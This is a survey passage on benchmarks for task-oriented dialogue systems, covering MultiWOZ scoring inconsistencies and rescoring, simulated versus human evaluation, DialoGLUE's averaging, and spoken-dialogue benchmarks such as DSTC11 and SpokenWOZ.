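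The most consequential differences were in the code for Inform and Success. Suppose a user wants a cheap hotel in the north, but the system misses the word "cheap". Its search returns five hotels in the north, two of them cheap. Some scoring code picks one of the five at random, so the system passes 40 per cent of the time. A second version passes the system if any of the five fits the goal, and a third fails it unless all five do. The code for four of the seven end-to-end systems used the lenient "any" rule and also ignored the other search constraints once the state contained a hotel's name. The recorded conversation often supplies that name, so a system could pass without tracking what the user wanted.

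Nekvinda and Dušek obtained the systems' outputs from their developers, ran published models or, in two cases, retrained the system. They then scored all the outputs with the same program, using the strict "all" rule.

| System | Inform, reported | Inform, rescored | Success, reported | Success, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end** | | | | |
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| MinTL | 80.0 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
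| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| AuGPT | 91.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 60.5 |
| LABES | 78.1 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DoTS | 86.7 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 68.7 |
| **Policy optimisation** | | | | |
| MarCo | 92.5 | 94.5 | 77.8 | 87.2 |
| HDSA | 82.9 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| HDNO | 92.8 | 93.3 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| SFN | 82.7 | 93.4 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| UniConv | 84.7 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 58.7 |
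| LAVA | 97.5 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 93.5 |

UBAR had led SOLOIST by about nine points on Success but now trailed it by two. Two points is about one standard error on 1,000 dialogues, so SOLOIST may not be better. Nekvinda and Dušek attribute UBAR's high reported figures to the use of some correct answers during evaluation. SOLOIST and AuGPT had reported identical Success rates but ended up 12 points apart. Among the policy-optimisation systems, UniConv fell from fourth to last, and SFN went from four points behind UniConv to almost 24 ahead.

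BLEU varied less, by up to about two points depending on the placeholder style, but the gaps between systems were also small. MarCo beat UniConv by 1.1 points with one style and lost by 0.8 with another.

Nekvinda and Dušek scored the systems again with several of the lenient rules switched on, to test whether lenient scoring code explained the inflated figures. DAMD's Success rate rose from 47.6 to 63.0, slightly above what its developers had reported. Scoring code therefore seems to account for most of the drop in DAMD's score, though DAMD was one of the two systems they had retrained. They couldn't run significance tests, and the systems had not all used the same version of the dataset, but neither problem is likely to explain shifts of 10 or 20 points.

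Their published scorer gives later researchers a single way to normalise placeholders, search the database and compute each metric. It also measures how varied the replies are, which the usual metrics do not. LAVA, trained by reinforcement learning, scored higher on Inform and Success than the human clerks' replies, which got 93.7 and 90.9. But it used only 708 distinct three-word sequences across the test set, while the clerks used 25,212.

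The data still has flaws that the scorer can't fix. In 174 of the 1,000 test dialogues, the user's goal also appears in the training or validation data, and the test set contains no new slot values. In theory, a system could do well by memorising the database.

### Whether the scores predict success with a user

Even a consistently calculated BLEU score has limited meaning when many replies are right. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* A user asks for Indian food, and the recorded clerk asks about the price range. Asking about the area instead would also be right, but the wording wouldn't match the clerk's. For one strong system, MTTOD, 4,686 of 7,372 replies had BLEU scores below 1, although its overall score was 19.5. The low scores are partly due to how BLEU is calculated, since a reply that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores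 zero unless the code adjusts for this.

After the third tracking challenge, Henderson and colleagues had asked whether better tracker scores lead to better complete systems. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this on MultiWOZ in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* They assembled 16 text-based systems on ConvLab, an open-source dialogue platform, and had each talk to a simulated user that followed hand-written rules and pursued 1,000 fixed goals. In three systems that differed only in the tracker, the results ran in the opposite order to joint goal accuracy:

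| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Success of the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% |

The differences in accuracy are small, and noisy labels may explain them. But a system that used BERT to identify intents and slots, followed by a simple rule-based tracker, succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time. Takanobu and colleagues explain that the other trackers recorded only the user's constraints, so an intent such as confirming a booking time never reached the part of the system that chose the reply. BLEU did not predict success either. When they replaced the best system's sentence generator with one that had a much higher BLEU score (51.6 instead of 33.1), success fell from 80.9 to 43.0 per cent.

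They then hired 100 crowd workers to talk to each of five systems.

| System | Success on recorded dialogues | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rule-based tracker and policy | – | 80.9% | 62% |
| SUMBT tracker, rule-based policy | – | 27.8% | 27% |
| BERT, rule-based tracker, LaRL policy | 79.2% | 47.7% | 23% |
| SUMBT tracker, LaRL policy | 79.2% | 40.4% | 14% |
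| DAMD, end-to-end | 60.4% | 48.5% | 23% |

LaRL scored 79.2 per cent when given the correct state, so errors by other components explain some of its fall. That explanation does not apply to DAMD, whose success rate with people was well under half its score on recorded dialogues.

Tests with simulated users were more realistic than tests on recordings, but they could also rank systems wrongly. With the SUMBT tracker, simulated users succeeded more often under the LaRL policy than under the rules, while people succeeded 27 per cent of the time with the rules and 14 per cent with LaRL. If each worker held one conversation, that gap between the human results is a little over twice its standard error. Takanobu and colleagues found correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 between simulated and human results, and recommend simulation mainly for early development.

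The combined score would also have misled a developer choosing between LaRL and a rival policy, HDSA. Their published figures give HDSA a combined score of 99.5 and LaRL 93.8, because HDSA's BLEU is almost 11 points higher. But when the two were tested in otherwise identical systems, simulated users succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time with LaRL and 34.3 per cent with HDSA.

Developers can also train a system to suit its simulated user. Cheng and colleagues trained MTTOD and their simulator together, rewarding both for success, and raised the Success rate from 91.0 to 97.1 per cent. Some replies deteriorated into phrases like "cote is cb21uf", a restaurant's name followed by its postcode. The result shows only that two programs trained together can complete MultiWOZ's tasks, though Cheng and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be solved.

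### MultiWOZ since the standard scorer

Researchers only partly adopted the standard scorer. According to SourcePulse's *multiwoz by budzianowski*, an automatic summary of the dataset's official repository, some older results may not be comparable because the evaluation scripts differed. A July 2026 copy of the public leaderboard NLP-progress still lists developers' own figures, including MarCo's 77.8 for Success instead of the rescored 87.2. Cheng and colleagues applied one set of scripts to all their systems, so their own comparison was fair. But their version of UBAR scored 82.8 for Success on recorded dialogues, against 70.3 in Prague, and a reader can't tell how much of that gap comes from the scripts rather than the system.

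MultiWOZ is still in wide use. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) calls it the most widely used large dataset for task-oriented dialogue. Researchers use it to test how well systems track dialogue state, as in *DarwinTOD* (2026), and how well they write replies, as in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026). Some still run complete systems against the recorded users. In *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), some conversations ended before all of the recorded user's turns had been used.

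Other papers test systems with simulated users. The Prague scorer does not apply to these tests because it was made for replies to recorded turns. *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026) uses MultiWOZ 2.1 with the second version of ConvLab, to compare fairly with earlier work. *Lost with a Map* (2026) uses MultiWOZ 2.2 with the third version of ConvLab and fixes 1,000 test goals in advance. Before comparing success rates from the two papers, a reader would have to check that the goals, simulated users and scoring code match.

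## DialoGLUE: a GLUE for task-oriented dialogue in text

Mehri and colleagues released DialoGLUE in September 2020, with the data, metrics and scoring code fixed from the start to keep results comparable. MultiWOZ had no common scorer until Nekvinda and Dušek published one, and by then researchers had spent three years reporting results that could not be compared. DialoGLUE copies GLUE more directly than any other dialogue suite does, including its public leaderboard and single average score.

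DialoGLUE had a partly commercial motive. Amazon's Alexa group hosted the suite as an open challenge, and Amazon Science's *Amazon launches online challenge to spur research on generalizing dialogue agents* explains that the work of extending an assistant often grows in proportion to the number of domains added. A developer with a good restaurant-booking system would like to add hotels without starting again. DialoGLUE therefore tests how well a pretrained language model adapts to new dialogue tasks, rather than which complete system converses best.

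### Seven datasets and four tasks

Mehri and colleagues converted seven published datasets to a common format. The table gives plain BERT's scores when trained on all the data and on roughly a tenth of it.

| Dataset | Task | What the system works out | Metric | BERT, all data | BERT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | intent prediction | which of 77 banking requests a customer is making | accuracy | 93.0 | 79.9 |
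| HWU64 | intent prediction | which of 64 requests to a home assistant, in 21 domains | accuracy | 89.9 | 81.7 |
| CLINC150 | intent prediction | which of 150 requests, in 10 domains | accuracy | 95.9 | 89.5 |
| Restaurant8K | slot filling | date, time, party size and names in a restaurant booking | F1 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| DSTC8 | slot filling | details of buses, events, homes and rental cars | F1 | 90.1 | 45.1 |
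| TOP | semantic parsing | intents nested inside other intents, with their slots | exact match | 81.9 | 74.4 |
| MultiWOZ 2.1 | dialogue state tracking | everything the user has asked for so far | joint goal accuracy | 56.3 | 4.7 |

Semantic parsing is the only one of these tasks that the earlier benchmarks lacked. In an example from Amazon Science, someone says "Get me tickets to Hamilton". The system has to find the theatre where *Hamilton* is playing before it can buy tickets, so the intent to find the theatre is nested inside the intent to buy tickets. Under exact match, a parse counts as correct only if the whole structure is right.

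Entrants ran their models on the test data and uploaded the predictions to EvalAI, a website that hosts machine-learning challenges. They could submit at any time, in a full-data setting, a 10 per cent setting or both. Unlike GLUE's organisers, Mehri and colleagues had no unpublished labels, because other groups had already released the seven datasets. An entrant could therefore look up the correct answers.

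### Exchanging only the encoder

An encoder is a model, such as BERT, that turns text into lists of numbers representing its meaning. A second component turns those numbers into an answer. For each task, Mehri and colleagues kept the second component fixed and changed only the encoder, so one encoder couldn't score higher than another because of a better second component. For intent prediction, this component is a single layer that picks an intent from the encoder's summary of the utterance. For slot filling, a similar layer labels each word as the beginning of a slot value, the inside of one, or neither. For state tracking, it is TripPy, an existing tracker, with its own encoder replaced by the one being tested.

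An experiment on another suite shows why this control is necessary. Chapuis, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Pre-training for Sequence Labelling in Spoken Dialog*, introduced SILICONE, a collection of labelling tasks made mostly from transcribed conversations. They tested two encoders with three decoders, the components that assign the labels.

| Decoder | BERT | Recurrent encoder |
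|---|---|---|
| simple classifier | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| GRU, which labels utterances in sequence | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| CRF, which scores the whole sequence of labels | 72.8 | 70.5 |

BERT beats the weaker encoder with every decoder. But a group that paired BERT with a GRU would have scored lower than a group that paired the weaker encoder with a CRF, and might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which encoder was better. Switching BERT's decoder changed its score by up to 2.9 points, whereas the best encoder that Chapuis and colleagues built beat BERT by only 1.5.

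Mehri and colleagues compared four encoders on DialoGLUE: BERT, ConvBERT, BERT-DG and ConvBERT-DG. ConvBERT is BERT trained further on a large collection of open-domain conversations. BERT-DG and ConvBERT-DG were also trained on the text of the DialoGLUE datasets, without labels. This extra training used masked language modelling, in which the model predicts words that have been hidden from it.

DialoGLUE reports results for each encoder trained in four ways: directly on the labelled task, or with the masked-word exercise on the task's own text added beforehand, during training, or both. The best of the sixteen combinations, ConvBERT with some form of this exercise, averaged 86.89, compared with 86.08 for plain BERT. Without the exercise, ConvBERT averaged 86.01, so further training on conversations did not raise the average by itself. According to Amazon Science, the baselines matched or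 beat the best published results on five of the seven datasets.

### How the average ranks the models

The official score is the mean of the seven dataset scores. The combination with the best MultiWOZ result, a variant of ConvBERT-DG, has the lowest average of the sixteen because it did very badly on TOP.

| Model | TOP | MultiWOZ | Mean of seven | Mean without TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.90 | 56.30 | 86.08 | 86.78 |
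| ConvBERT, best average | 82.08 | 56.56 | 86.89 | 87.69 |
| ConvBERT-DG, best on MultiWOZ | 53.97 | 58.70 | 82.78 | 87.58 |

Without TOP, the last-placed model rises to third, and another variant of ConvBERT-DG takes first place with 88.00. To see how much depends on the weight of this one dataset, let *w* be the share of the score that TOP receives, with the other six sharing the rest equally:

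S(w) = w × TOP + (1 − w) × mean of the other six

DialoGLUE gives TOP a weight, w, of 1/7, or about 14 per cent. For BERT, S(w) = 86.78 − 4.88w, and for the ConvBERT-DG variant, S(w) = 87.58 − 33.61w. The variant therefore ranks above BERT only if TOP gets less than about 2.8 per cent of the weight.

Raising the weight of MultiWOZ helps the variant much less. MultiWOZ would have to count for about 71 per cent of the total before the variant overtook the best-average ConvBERT, which scores only 2.14 points lower on it. For a developer who needs a state tracker for bookings, the MultiWOZ score is more useful than the average. But a developer who wants one encoder for every task has good reason to avoid a model that fails at parsing.

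Weighting the datasets equally also gives intent prediction 43 per cent of the score, because it supplies three of the seven. If the four tasks counted equally instead, the best ConvBERT would still lead BERT, by 81.6 to 81.0. The gap is slightly smaller than the official one because ConvBERT gained most on intent prediction.

ConvBERT-DG's weakness on TOP looks real, since two other variants of the model also scored well below BERT, at 72.2 and 76.4. But its low score may be partly due to chance, because each full-data figure comes from a single training run. One of the printed averages is also wrong. ConvBERT with the masked-word exercise during training is listed at 85.97, just below BERT, but its seven scores average 86.60.

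The ranking reverses with a tenth of the training data. The 10 per cent figures below are averages over the five random seeds. All the rows use direct training on the labelled task, so only the encoder differs.

| Encoder | All data, mean | 10% data, mean | 10% data, MultiWOZ | 10% data, mean without MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.1 | 66.1 | 4.7 | 76.3 |
| ConvBERT | 86.0 | 68.0 | 5.9 | 78.4 |
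| ConvBERT-DG | 82.9 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 77.9 |

ConvBERT-DG goes from last to first, but 6.3 points of its 7.7-point lead over BERT come from MultiWOZ. On the other six datasets it does slightly worse than ConvBERT. BERT's score of 4.7 per cent probably means that training the tracker failed, which is useful to know about BERT but a poor basis for ranking encoders on seven datasets. ConvBERT-DG's earlier training on MultiWOZ's text may be why its tracker trained successfully.

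### Typos, speech errors and real conversations

Six of the seven datasets consist of single utterances, and only MultiWOZ requires a model to follow a conversation. All the data is text, without speech recognition errors. Two other suites partly address these limitations.

*RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests how systems cope with users whose writing is less tidy than that of paid crowd workers. It uses four MultiWOZ domains, allows only 50 training dialogues for each, and tests both state tracking and complete written replies. The test answers are private. Crowd workers rewrote each user turn in four ways: as a paraphrase, at greater length, more briefly and with typing errors.

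For speech, Peng and colleagues had a synthesiser read the turns aloud, added background noise and ran the audio through a recogniser. The recogniser turned "entrance fee" into "entrance phi" and "what's available" into "once available". Its word error rate was 30 per cent, lower than the 36 to 44 per cent on the live Pittsburgh bus information line in 2010.

The table shows joint goal accuracy for three models. SOLOIST is the language model GPT-2 with further training on task-oriented dialogues. The last column shows results with adversarial training added, which slightly alters the model's internal representation of each word in the direction that causes the most errors and trains the model to answer correctly anyway.

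| User turns | GPT-2 | SOLOIST | SOLOIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 40.5 | 53.2 | 55.5 |
| paraphrased | 31.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| shortened | 28.8 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| lengthened | 30.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| with typing errors | 22.3 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| with speech errors | 31.4 | 36.8 | 39.0 |

SOLOIST led GPT-2 by almost 13 points on the original turns but by less than half a point on those with typing errors. Testing only on clean text would have led people to expect a much larger benefit in use. Speech errors lowered SOLOIST's joint goal accuracy by 16 points but the combined score for its replies by less than 6 (from 76.1 to 70.5), so the estimated damage depends on the metric.

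RADDLE has two more tests. One uses dialogues with a reminder service that contain names and values absent from the training data. The other mixes in irrelevant remarks, some from Reddit and Twitter, which the system should flag. Adversarial training raised SOLOIST's overall average from 59.1 to 61.0 but lowered its F1 for spotting irrelevant remarks from 96.2 to 89.9. Peng and colleagues suspect that a model trained to handle disturbed input also accepts input it should reject.

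RADDLE's average is the unweighted mean of sixteen scores, six of which are combined scores with a maximum of 200, while the others have a maximum of 100. A system can therefore gain more from improving its replies than from tracking the dialogue state correctly, and the paper gives no reason for favoring replies.

Peng and colleagues also asked entrants to spend no more than about an hour of GPU time adapting each model. This limit would help small research groups and remove one unfair advantage, but it does not cover pretraining, which gave SOLOIST its lead over GPT-2.

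SILICONE mostly uses transcripts of people talking, whereas RADDLE only simulates spoken language. Its ten tasks draw on eight collections, including telephone conversations between strangers, meetings, calls to British Telecom operators, scenes from a television series, and DailyDialog, which consists of written dialogues. In half of the tasks, the model labels dialogue acts, such as questions, statements and backchannels (short sounds like "mm-hm" that show attention). In the other half, it labels emotion or sentiment. The model receives several utterances at a time, so it can use earlier ones as context.

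Chapuis and colleagues found that training on dialogue helps with dialogue tasks. They compared two small encoders of similar design, one built from layers of BERT and the other trained on film and television subtitles. The subtitle encoder did about as well as the BERT one on dialogue acts (80.8 per cent accuracy against 80.5) and better on emotion and sentiment (64.0 against 61.1). Subtitles are mostly scripted, so training on real conversations might help more.

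Chapuis and colleagues also had to divide four of the collections into training and test data, because no official division existed. For emotion, some groups had reported accuracy while others used a weighted F-score. Chapuis and colleagues chose accuracy for everything, which makes the results comparable but rewards a model for guessing the most common emotion.

SILICONE still gives models only transcripts, although some of its collections include audio and even video. On IEMOCAP, in which actors perform emotional scenes, the best encoder identified the emotion 45 per cent of the time. SILICONE's results can't show how much hearing the actors' voices might help.

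### Models that write their answers

DialoGLUE's fixed layers are designed for an encoder. A generative model such as T5 writes its answer as text, so a layer that picks one of 77 intents doesn't fit it naturally. In *UniPCM*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by rewriting all the tasks as text generation. To classify an intent, the model reads the utterance and a short instruction, then writes the intent's name. They kept the original metrics but replaced TripPy with a tracker that generates text.

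This let them test T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, but the comparison no longer held the tracker constant. On MultiWOZ, Flan-T5 scored 58.7 and the ConvBERT variant with the best average scored 56.6. The difference could come from the language model, the tracker or both.

Cai and colleagues also found a bug in the original scripts that had lowered scores on DSTC8, a slot-filling dataset. With a tenth of the data, plain T5 scored 74.7 after the fix, while SPACE-2, a strong encoder tested with the old scripts, had scored 54.4. The bug probably explains much of this gap, since SPACE-2 beat T5 by 88.9 to 85.3 on Restaurant8K, the other slot-filling dataset. Because of the bug, Cai and colleagues left DSTC8 out of their averages, which cover six datasets and can't be compared with the official ones. Copying old results is also risky, as the TOD-BERT row in their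 full-data table repeats the scores that Mehri and colleagues had published for plain BERT.

A fixed architecture does not control for pretraining data either. *SPACE-2* (2022) pretrains an encoder on a large collection of labelled and unlabelled dialogues. The encoder averaged 88.10 on DialoGLUE, 1.21 points above the best baseline. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, the paper also trains the best ConvBERT on the same collection. This ConvBERT scored 87.42, so a little under half of the improvement came from the additional data. Few later users of a benchmark run this kind of comparison, and a leaderboard that collects only answers can't require it.

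### The leaderboard and the remaining headroom

Soon after the launch, entrants found they could climb the leaderboard without a new model. DeepPavlov, which develops open-source tools for conversational systems, announced in an undated post, *DialoGLUE benchmark*, that it had taken first place. It had trained "the same models with augmented data", meaning extra training examples made from existing ones. Augmenting data is a legitimate way to improve a system, but it doesn't show which encoder is better.

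Later results appeared in papers, and some, such as those in *UniPCM*, were on altered tasks. Amazon now marks its collection of baseline models as "Not currently being updated".

Models trained on the full data have little left to gain on most of the suite. *SPACE-2* reports between 94 and 98 per cent on the three intent datasets and 96 on Restaurant8K. On the six datasets that Cai and colleagues averaged, their own model scored 87.59 and SPACE-2 scored 87.56. The gap widened to 83.7 against 81.9 with a tenth of the data, so the small-data setting still distinguished between models in 2023.

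SPACE-2 reached only 59.5 per cent on MultiWOZ, but it had little room for genuine improvement. DialoGLUE uses version 2.1, on which a tracker that gave only Ye and colleagues' corrected answers would score about 60 per cent. Scores on MultiWOZ remain low in recent work, with *GEM* (2026) listing earlier trackers at 54.2 and 57.4 per cent on version 2.2. These low scores are weak evidence that state tracking is still hard.

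It is harder to establish whether large language models have saturated DialoGLUE, because none of these papers tests a current model on all seven datasets. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), which covers part of the question, used GPT-4o to add speakers to MultiWOZ 2.1 dialogues and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the state markedly less well than with one user. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gap. Still, the experiment suggests that following several people is a harder test for a strong model than the original single-user dialogues.

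## DSTC10 and SpokenWOZ: the same tasks with real speech

DialoGLUE contains no speech, and RADDLE only simulates it. Starting in 2021, three benchmarks tested the same kind of trackers on turns spoken by people. Scores were much lower on all three, though speech was not always the main reason.

Researchers now use four kinds of dialogue data. MultiWOZ is typed dialogue. For the eleventh round of the tracking challenge series (DSTC11), the organisers paid people to read MultiWOZ's user turns aloud and used a speech synthesiser to produce a second spoken version, so both sets of recordings keep the wording of typed messages. SpokenWOZ contains recordings of spontaneous telephone conversations between pairs of people.

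### DSTC10: trackers trained on typing

For the tenth round, Kim, Liu and colleagues (*How Robust R U?*, 2021) recorded 107 conversations, about four hours in total. One participant played a tourist in San Francisco with a list of goals, and the other played an agent with access to a database and a collection of short texts about hotels, restaurants and attractions. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 24 per cent on the tourists' turns, and in one conversation it turned "price range" into "pressure engine".

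Kim and colleagues trained TripPy, the tracker used in DialoGLUE, on MultiWOZ and tested it on the recordings. Its joint goal accuracy was 54.3 per cent on MultiWOZ and 0.4 per cent on the recordings, or about four correct turns out of 936.

Recognition errors explain little of this drop. When Kim and colleagues gave TripPy manual transcripts, its F1 for slot values was 48.6, compared with 43.2 on the recogniser's output and 90.8 on MultiWOZ. The new dialogues were also set in San Francisco instead of Cambridge, so they included districts and hotels that were absent from the tracker's training data, and the new database had about three times as many entries. The experiment can't separate the effect of new names from the effect of conversational wording.

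Speech recognition mattered much more in the other DSTC10 task. In that task, the database can't answer some of the user's questions, such as what a hotel charges for parking. The system has to detect these questions and select the right text from about 15,000. The table shows how often two systems ranked the right text first.

| System | DSTC9 test, mostly typed | DSTC10, recogniser's output |
|---|---|---|
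| GPT-2 baseline | 62.0% | 44.4% |
| Knover | 88.7% | 52.6% |

With manual transcripts of the spoken data, the GPT-2 baseline scored 62 per cent again, so speech recognition errors seem to explain its entire drop. Knover's lead shrank from 27 points to 8, so a reader who saw only the typed results would overestimate its advantage in a voice assistant.

Kim and colleagues also tried using the recogniser's ten best guesses for each utterance instead of only the first. For state tracking, they ran TripPy on several versions of the conversation and pooled the values it found, which helped only slightly. For the other task, they treated a turn as needing an outside text if any of the ten versions appeared to need one. This helped more, because the baseline had been missing over a third of those turns. Human raters scored the accuracy of the baseline's replies at 2.13 out of 5 with one guess, 2.56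 with ten and 3.04 with manual transcripts.

### DSTC11: the same dialogues typed, synthesised and read aloud

Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, designed a cleaner comparison by keeping the dialogues the same and changing only how the user's turns were delivered. They first had to repair MultiWOZ, because a tracker with near-record accuracy had memorised the place names in the training data. When they changed a request for a trip to Cambridge into one for New York, the tracker still output "cambridge".

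They therefore replaced the names in the evaluation dialogues with those of American cities, hotels and restaurants, and shifted the times. Even before any speech was involved, this cut some trackers' scores by more than half. A standard model fell from 55.4 to 20.8 per cent, and the "large" version of D3ST, which reads a short description of each slot, fell from 54.5 to 25.2 per cent.

Crowd workers then recorded the user turns twice, once word for word and once in their own words. The table gives joint goal accuracy for the largest D3ST model, which has 11 billion parameters. Soltau and colleagues trained it on about 100 versions of the training data that had different names in the dialogues. They used either the text itself or a speech recogniser's transcript of synthesised speech.

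| User turns | Trained on text | Trained on recogniser's output |
|---|---|---|
| typed | 52.8% | 43.0% |
| synthesised | 32.1% | 38.4% |
| read aloud by people | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| paraphrased aloud by people | 26.1% | 30.9% |

With the better training method for each row, the tracker loses 14 points when the turns are synthesised and 21 when people read them. Synthesised speech also overstates the benefit of the training method, which gains 6.3 points on synthetic voices but only 3.9 on people reading the same words. Recognition errors explain at least part of the difference, since the word error rate was 8 per cent for the synthesiser and 12 per cent for people. Soltau and colleagues concluded that synthesised speech cannot substitute for human speech. It may still be good enough for ranking similar systems, since the three sizes of D3ST ranked in the same order on both.

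The challenge entries showed a similar gap. *Is One Brick Enough to Break the Wall* (Druart, Vielzeuf and Estève, 2023) reports that the winning system scored 44.0 per cent on synthesised turns and 39.5 per cent on turns that people read aloud. All six teams built cascades, although the organisers had supplied audio for other designs.

Paraphrasing lowered the score in the right-hand column by surprisingly little, less than a point. One reason may be that the workers could see the typed turn and had to keep its names and times. Soltau and colleagues also discarded recordings that their recogniser transcribed too badly, which probably removed some of the hardest speech. They acknowledge that self-corrections are rarer in these recordings than in natural conversation.

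### SpokenWOZ and what typing leaves out

For *SpokenWOZ*, Si, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected conversations on a much larger scale. They hired 250 people from Canada, Singapore, China and South Africa to hold 5,700 telephone conversations, totalling 249 hours and about 203,000 turns. The agents searched the same Cambridge database as MultiWOZ's clerks. Si and colleagues also added a "profile" domain, in which the agent collects the caller's name, email address, phone number, ID number and licence plate. The project cost about $55,000.

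The conversations contain several features that are rare or absent in typed data:

| Feature | Example | What the tracker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| hesitation | "um let me think ah" | ignore it |
| self-correction | "in the south area, oh, sorry, in the north" | replace the first value |
| value spread across turns | a licence plate given as "n e", "8 6" and "g z w" | join the pieces in order |
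| value the caller implies | asking for sushi | record Japanese food |
| recognition error | "work worth house" for Warkworth House | recover the right name |

These features often occur together. One caller reads out a 16-digit ID number in groups of four, and the recogniser drops a digit from the first group. The caller later corrects "7 5 2 5" to "7 5 to 4" (the recogniser transcribes "two" as "to") and finishes with "double 9 0 3". The tracker has to change one digit in the middle of an incomplete number.

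Slots with implied values require reasoning about dates, quantities or meaning. A caller who says that today is Friday and the party will arrive tomorrow wants a booking for Saturday. Another asks for a table for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which SpokenWOZ labels as five people. The phrase could also mean seven, and the agent resolves the ambiguity by repeating the number.

The speech is only partly spontaneous. Si and colleagues marked a fifth of the values in the reasoning slots for callers to express indirectly, so indirectly expressed values may be more common here than in real calls. They also told agents not to interrupt with backchannels, to keep the voices from overlapping.

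The best baseline on SpokenWOZ, which combines text with the matching audio, reached 25.7 per cent joint goal accuracy. Its text-only version, SPACE, scored 22.7, compared with 57.5 on MultiWOZ. Leaving out slots whose values are spread across turns, such as long numbers and email addresses, raised the best score only to 28.2, so these slots are not the main difficulty. The length of the conversations probably matters more. They have about three times as many turns as MultiWOZ's, so an early mistake can affect many more turns.

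The best baseline completed 52.1 per cent of callers' requests when it also had to write the replies. Si and colleagues tested InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI, without further training. It completed 56.9 per cent of requests when it received the correct dialogue state and 18.5 per cent when it had to track the state itself.

Developers can add some of these features to synthesised speech. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) inserted hesitations, corrections and interruptions into typed dialogues before synthesising them. Raters judged the voices in plain synthesised speech about as natural as those in the SpokenWOZ recordings, but rated the realism of its hesitations 2.97 out of 5, compared with 3.76 after the additions. Lee and colleagues also trained a simulated caller on this data. GPT-4.1-mini's F1 for the final slots was 24 points lower on a recogniser's transcript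 of that caller than on the caller's exact words. With a general-purpose speech model as the caller, the drop was under 4 points. A synthesised test can therefore be easy or hard, depending on its script.

*RealTalk-CN* (2026) takes the more expensive route for Chinese, with about 150 hours of recorded conversation and labels for each type of disfluency.

### SpokenWOZ scores in 2025 and 2026

Joint goal accuracy on SpokenWOZ has risen by about 20 points since 2023.

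| What the system works from | Language model | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text and matching audio, best 2023 baseline | SPACE | 25.7% |
| prompting only, no training on the task | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 28.8% |
| audio of the current turn, text of earlier turns | OLMo, 1 billion | 34.7% |
| audio of the whole conversation | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 39.3% |
| corrected text, with an audio check on each value | two OLMo 2 models, 1 billion each | 40.1% |
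| audio of the current turn, text of earlier turns | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 42.2% |
| audio of the whole conversation | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 45.5% |

*The Speech-LLM Takes It All* (El Ghazal, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2025) reports the highest score. In the same paper, replacing the text of earlier turns with audio raised a small language model's exact-match score from 32.1 to 36.3 per cent, but accuracy still approached zero by the fortieth turn. One caveat to the Gemma results is that Google has not disclosed the model's training data, which may include SpokenWOZ's test dialogues.

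*Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) presents the two systems that combine current audio with earlier text. The prompted Llama result comes from *AURA* (2025), a voice assistant that can also use tools such as a calendar. None of these papers tests a 2026 frontier model, so the best published score among them, 45.5 per cent, does not measure what current AI can do.

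*AVERT* (Lee and Pfister, 2026) describes the system with the audio check. One model transcribes the audio and drafts the dialogue state, and another uses the transcript to correct the draft. A small third component then estimates whether the audio supports each candidate value, and the system combines these estimates over all the turns so far. It can therefore restore "leicester" when a later transcript has "lester".

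Lee and Pfister's system beats the best 1-billion-parameter rival by 0.8 points, but it uses two such models instead of one. Scoring rules make a bigger difference. Sedláček and colleagues replace each predicted value with the closest one in the database. El Ghazal and colleagues standardise times and accept a name if its spelling is at least 90 per cent similar to the right answer. Each approach adds about 3 points. On exact matching, Lee and Pfister still lead, by 37.7 to 36.3.

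Some leniency makes sense for names, because a database search can often find the right hotel despite a slight misspelling. It would be a mistake for ID numbers, because a sixteen-digit number with one wrong digit is still about 94 per cent similar to the correct one.

### How the data changes the comparison

Druart and colleagues built a cascade system and an end-to-end system from the same pretrained parts (the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model T5) and tested both on three kinds of speech.

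| Test data | Cascade | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, synthesised | 23.1% | 18.5% |
| MultiWOZ, read aloud | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| SpokenWOZ | 23.5% | 24.1% |

The cascade performs clearly better on MultiWOZ, but on SpokenWOZ the difference is within the margin of error. Druart and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the advantage of training all the parts together on natural audio. Another reason may be that a cascade's separate recogniser is better at spelling unfamiliar names. This would help more on the spoken MultiWOZ test, which uses names absent from its training data, than on SpokenWOZ, which draws on the same Cambridge database throughout.

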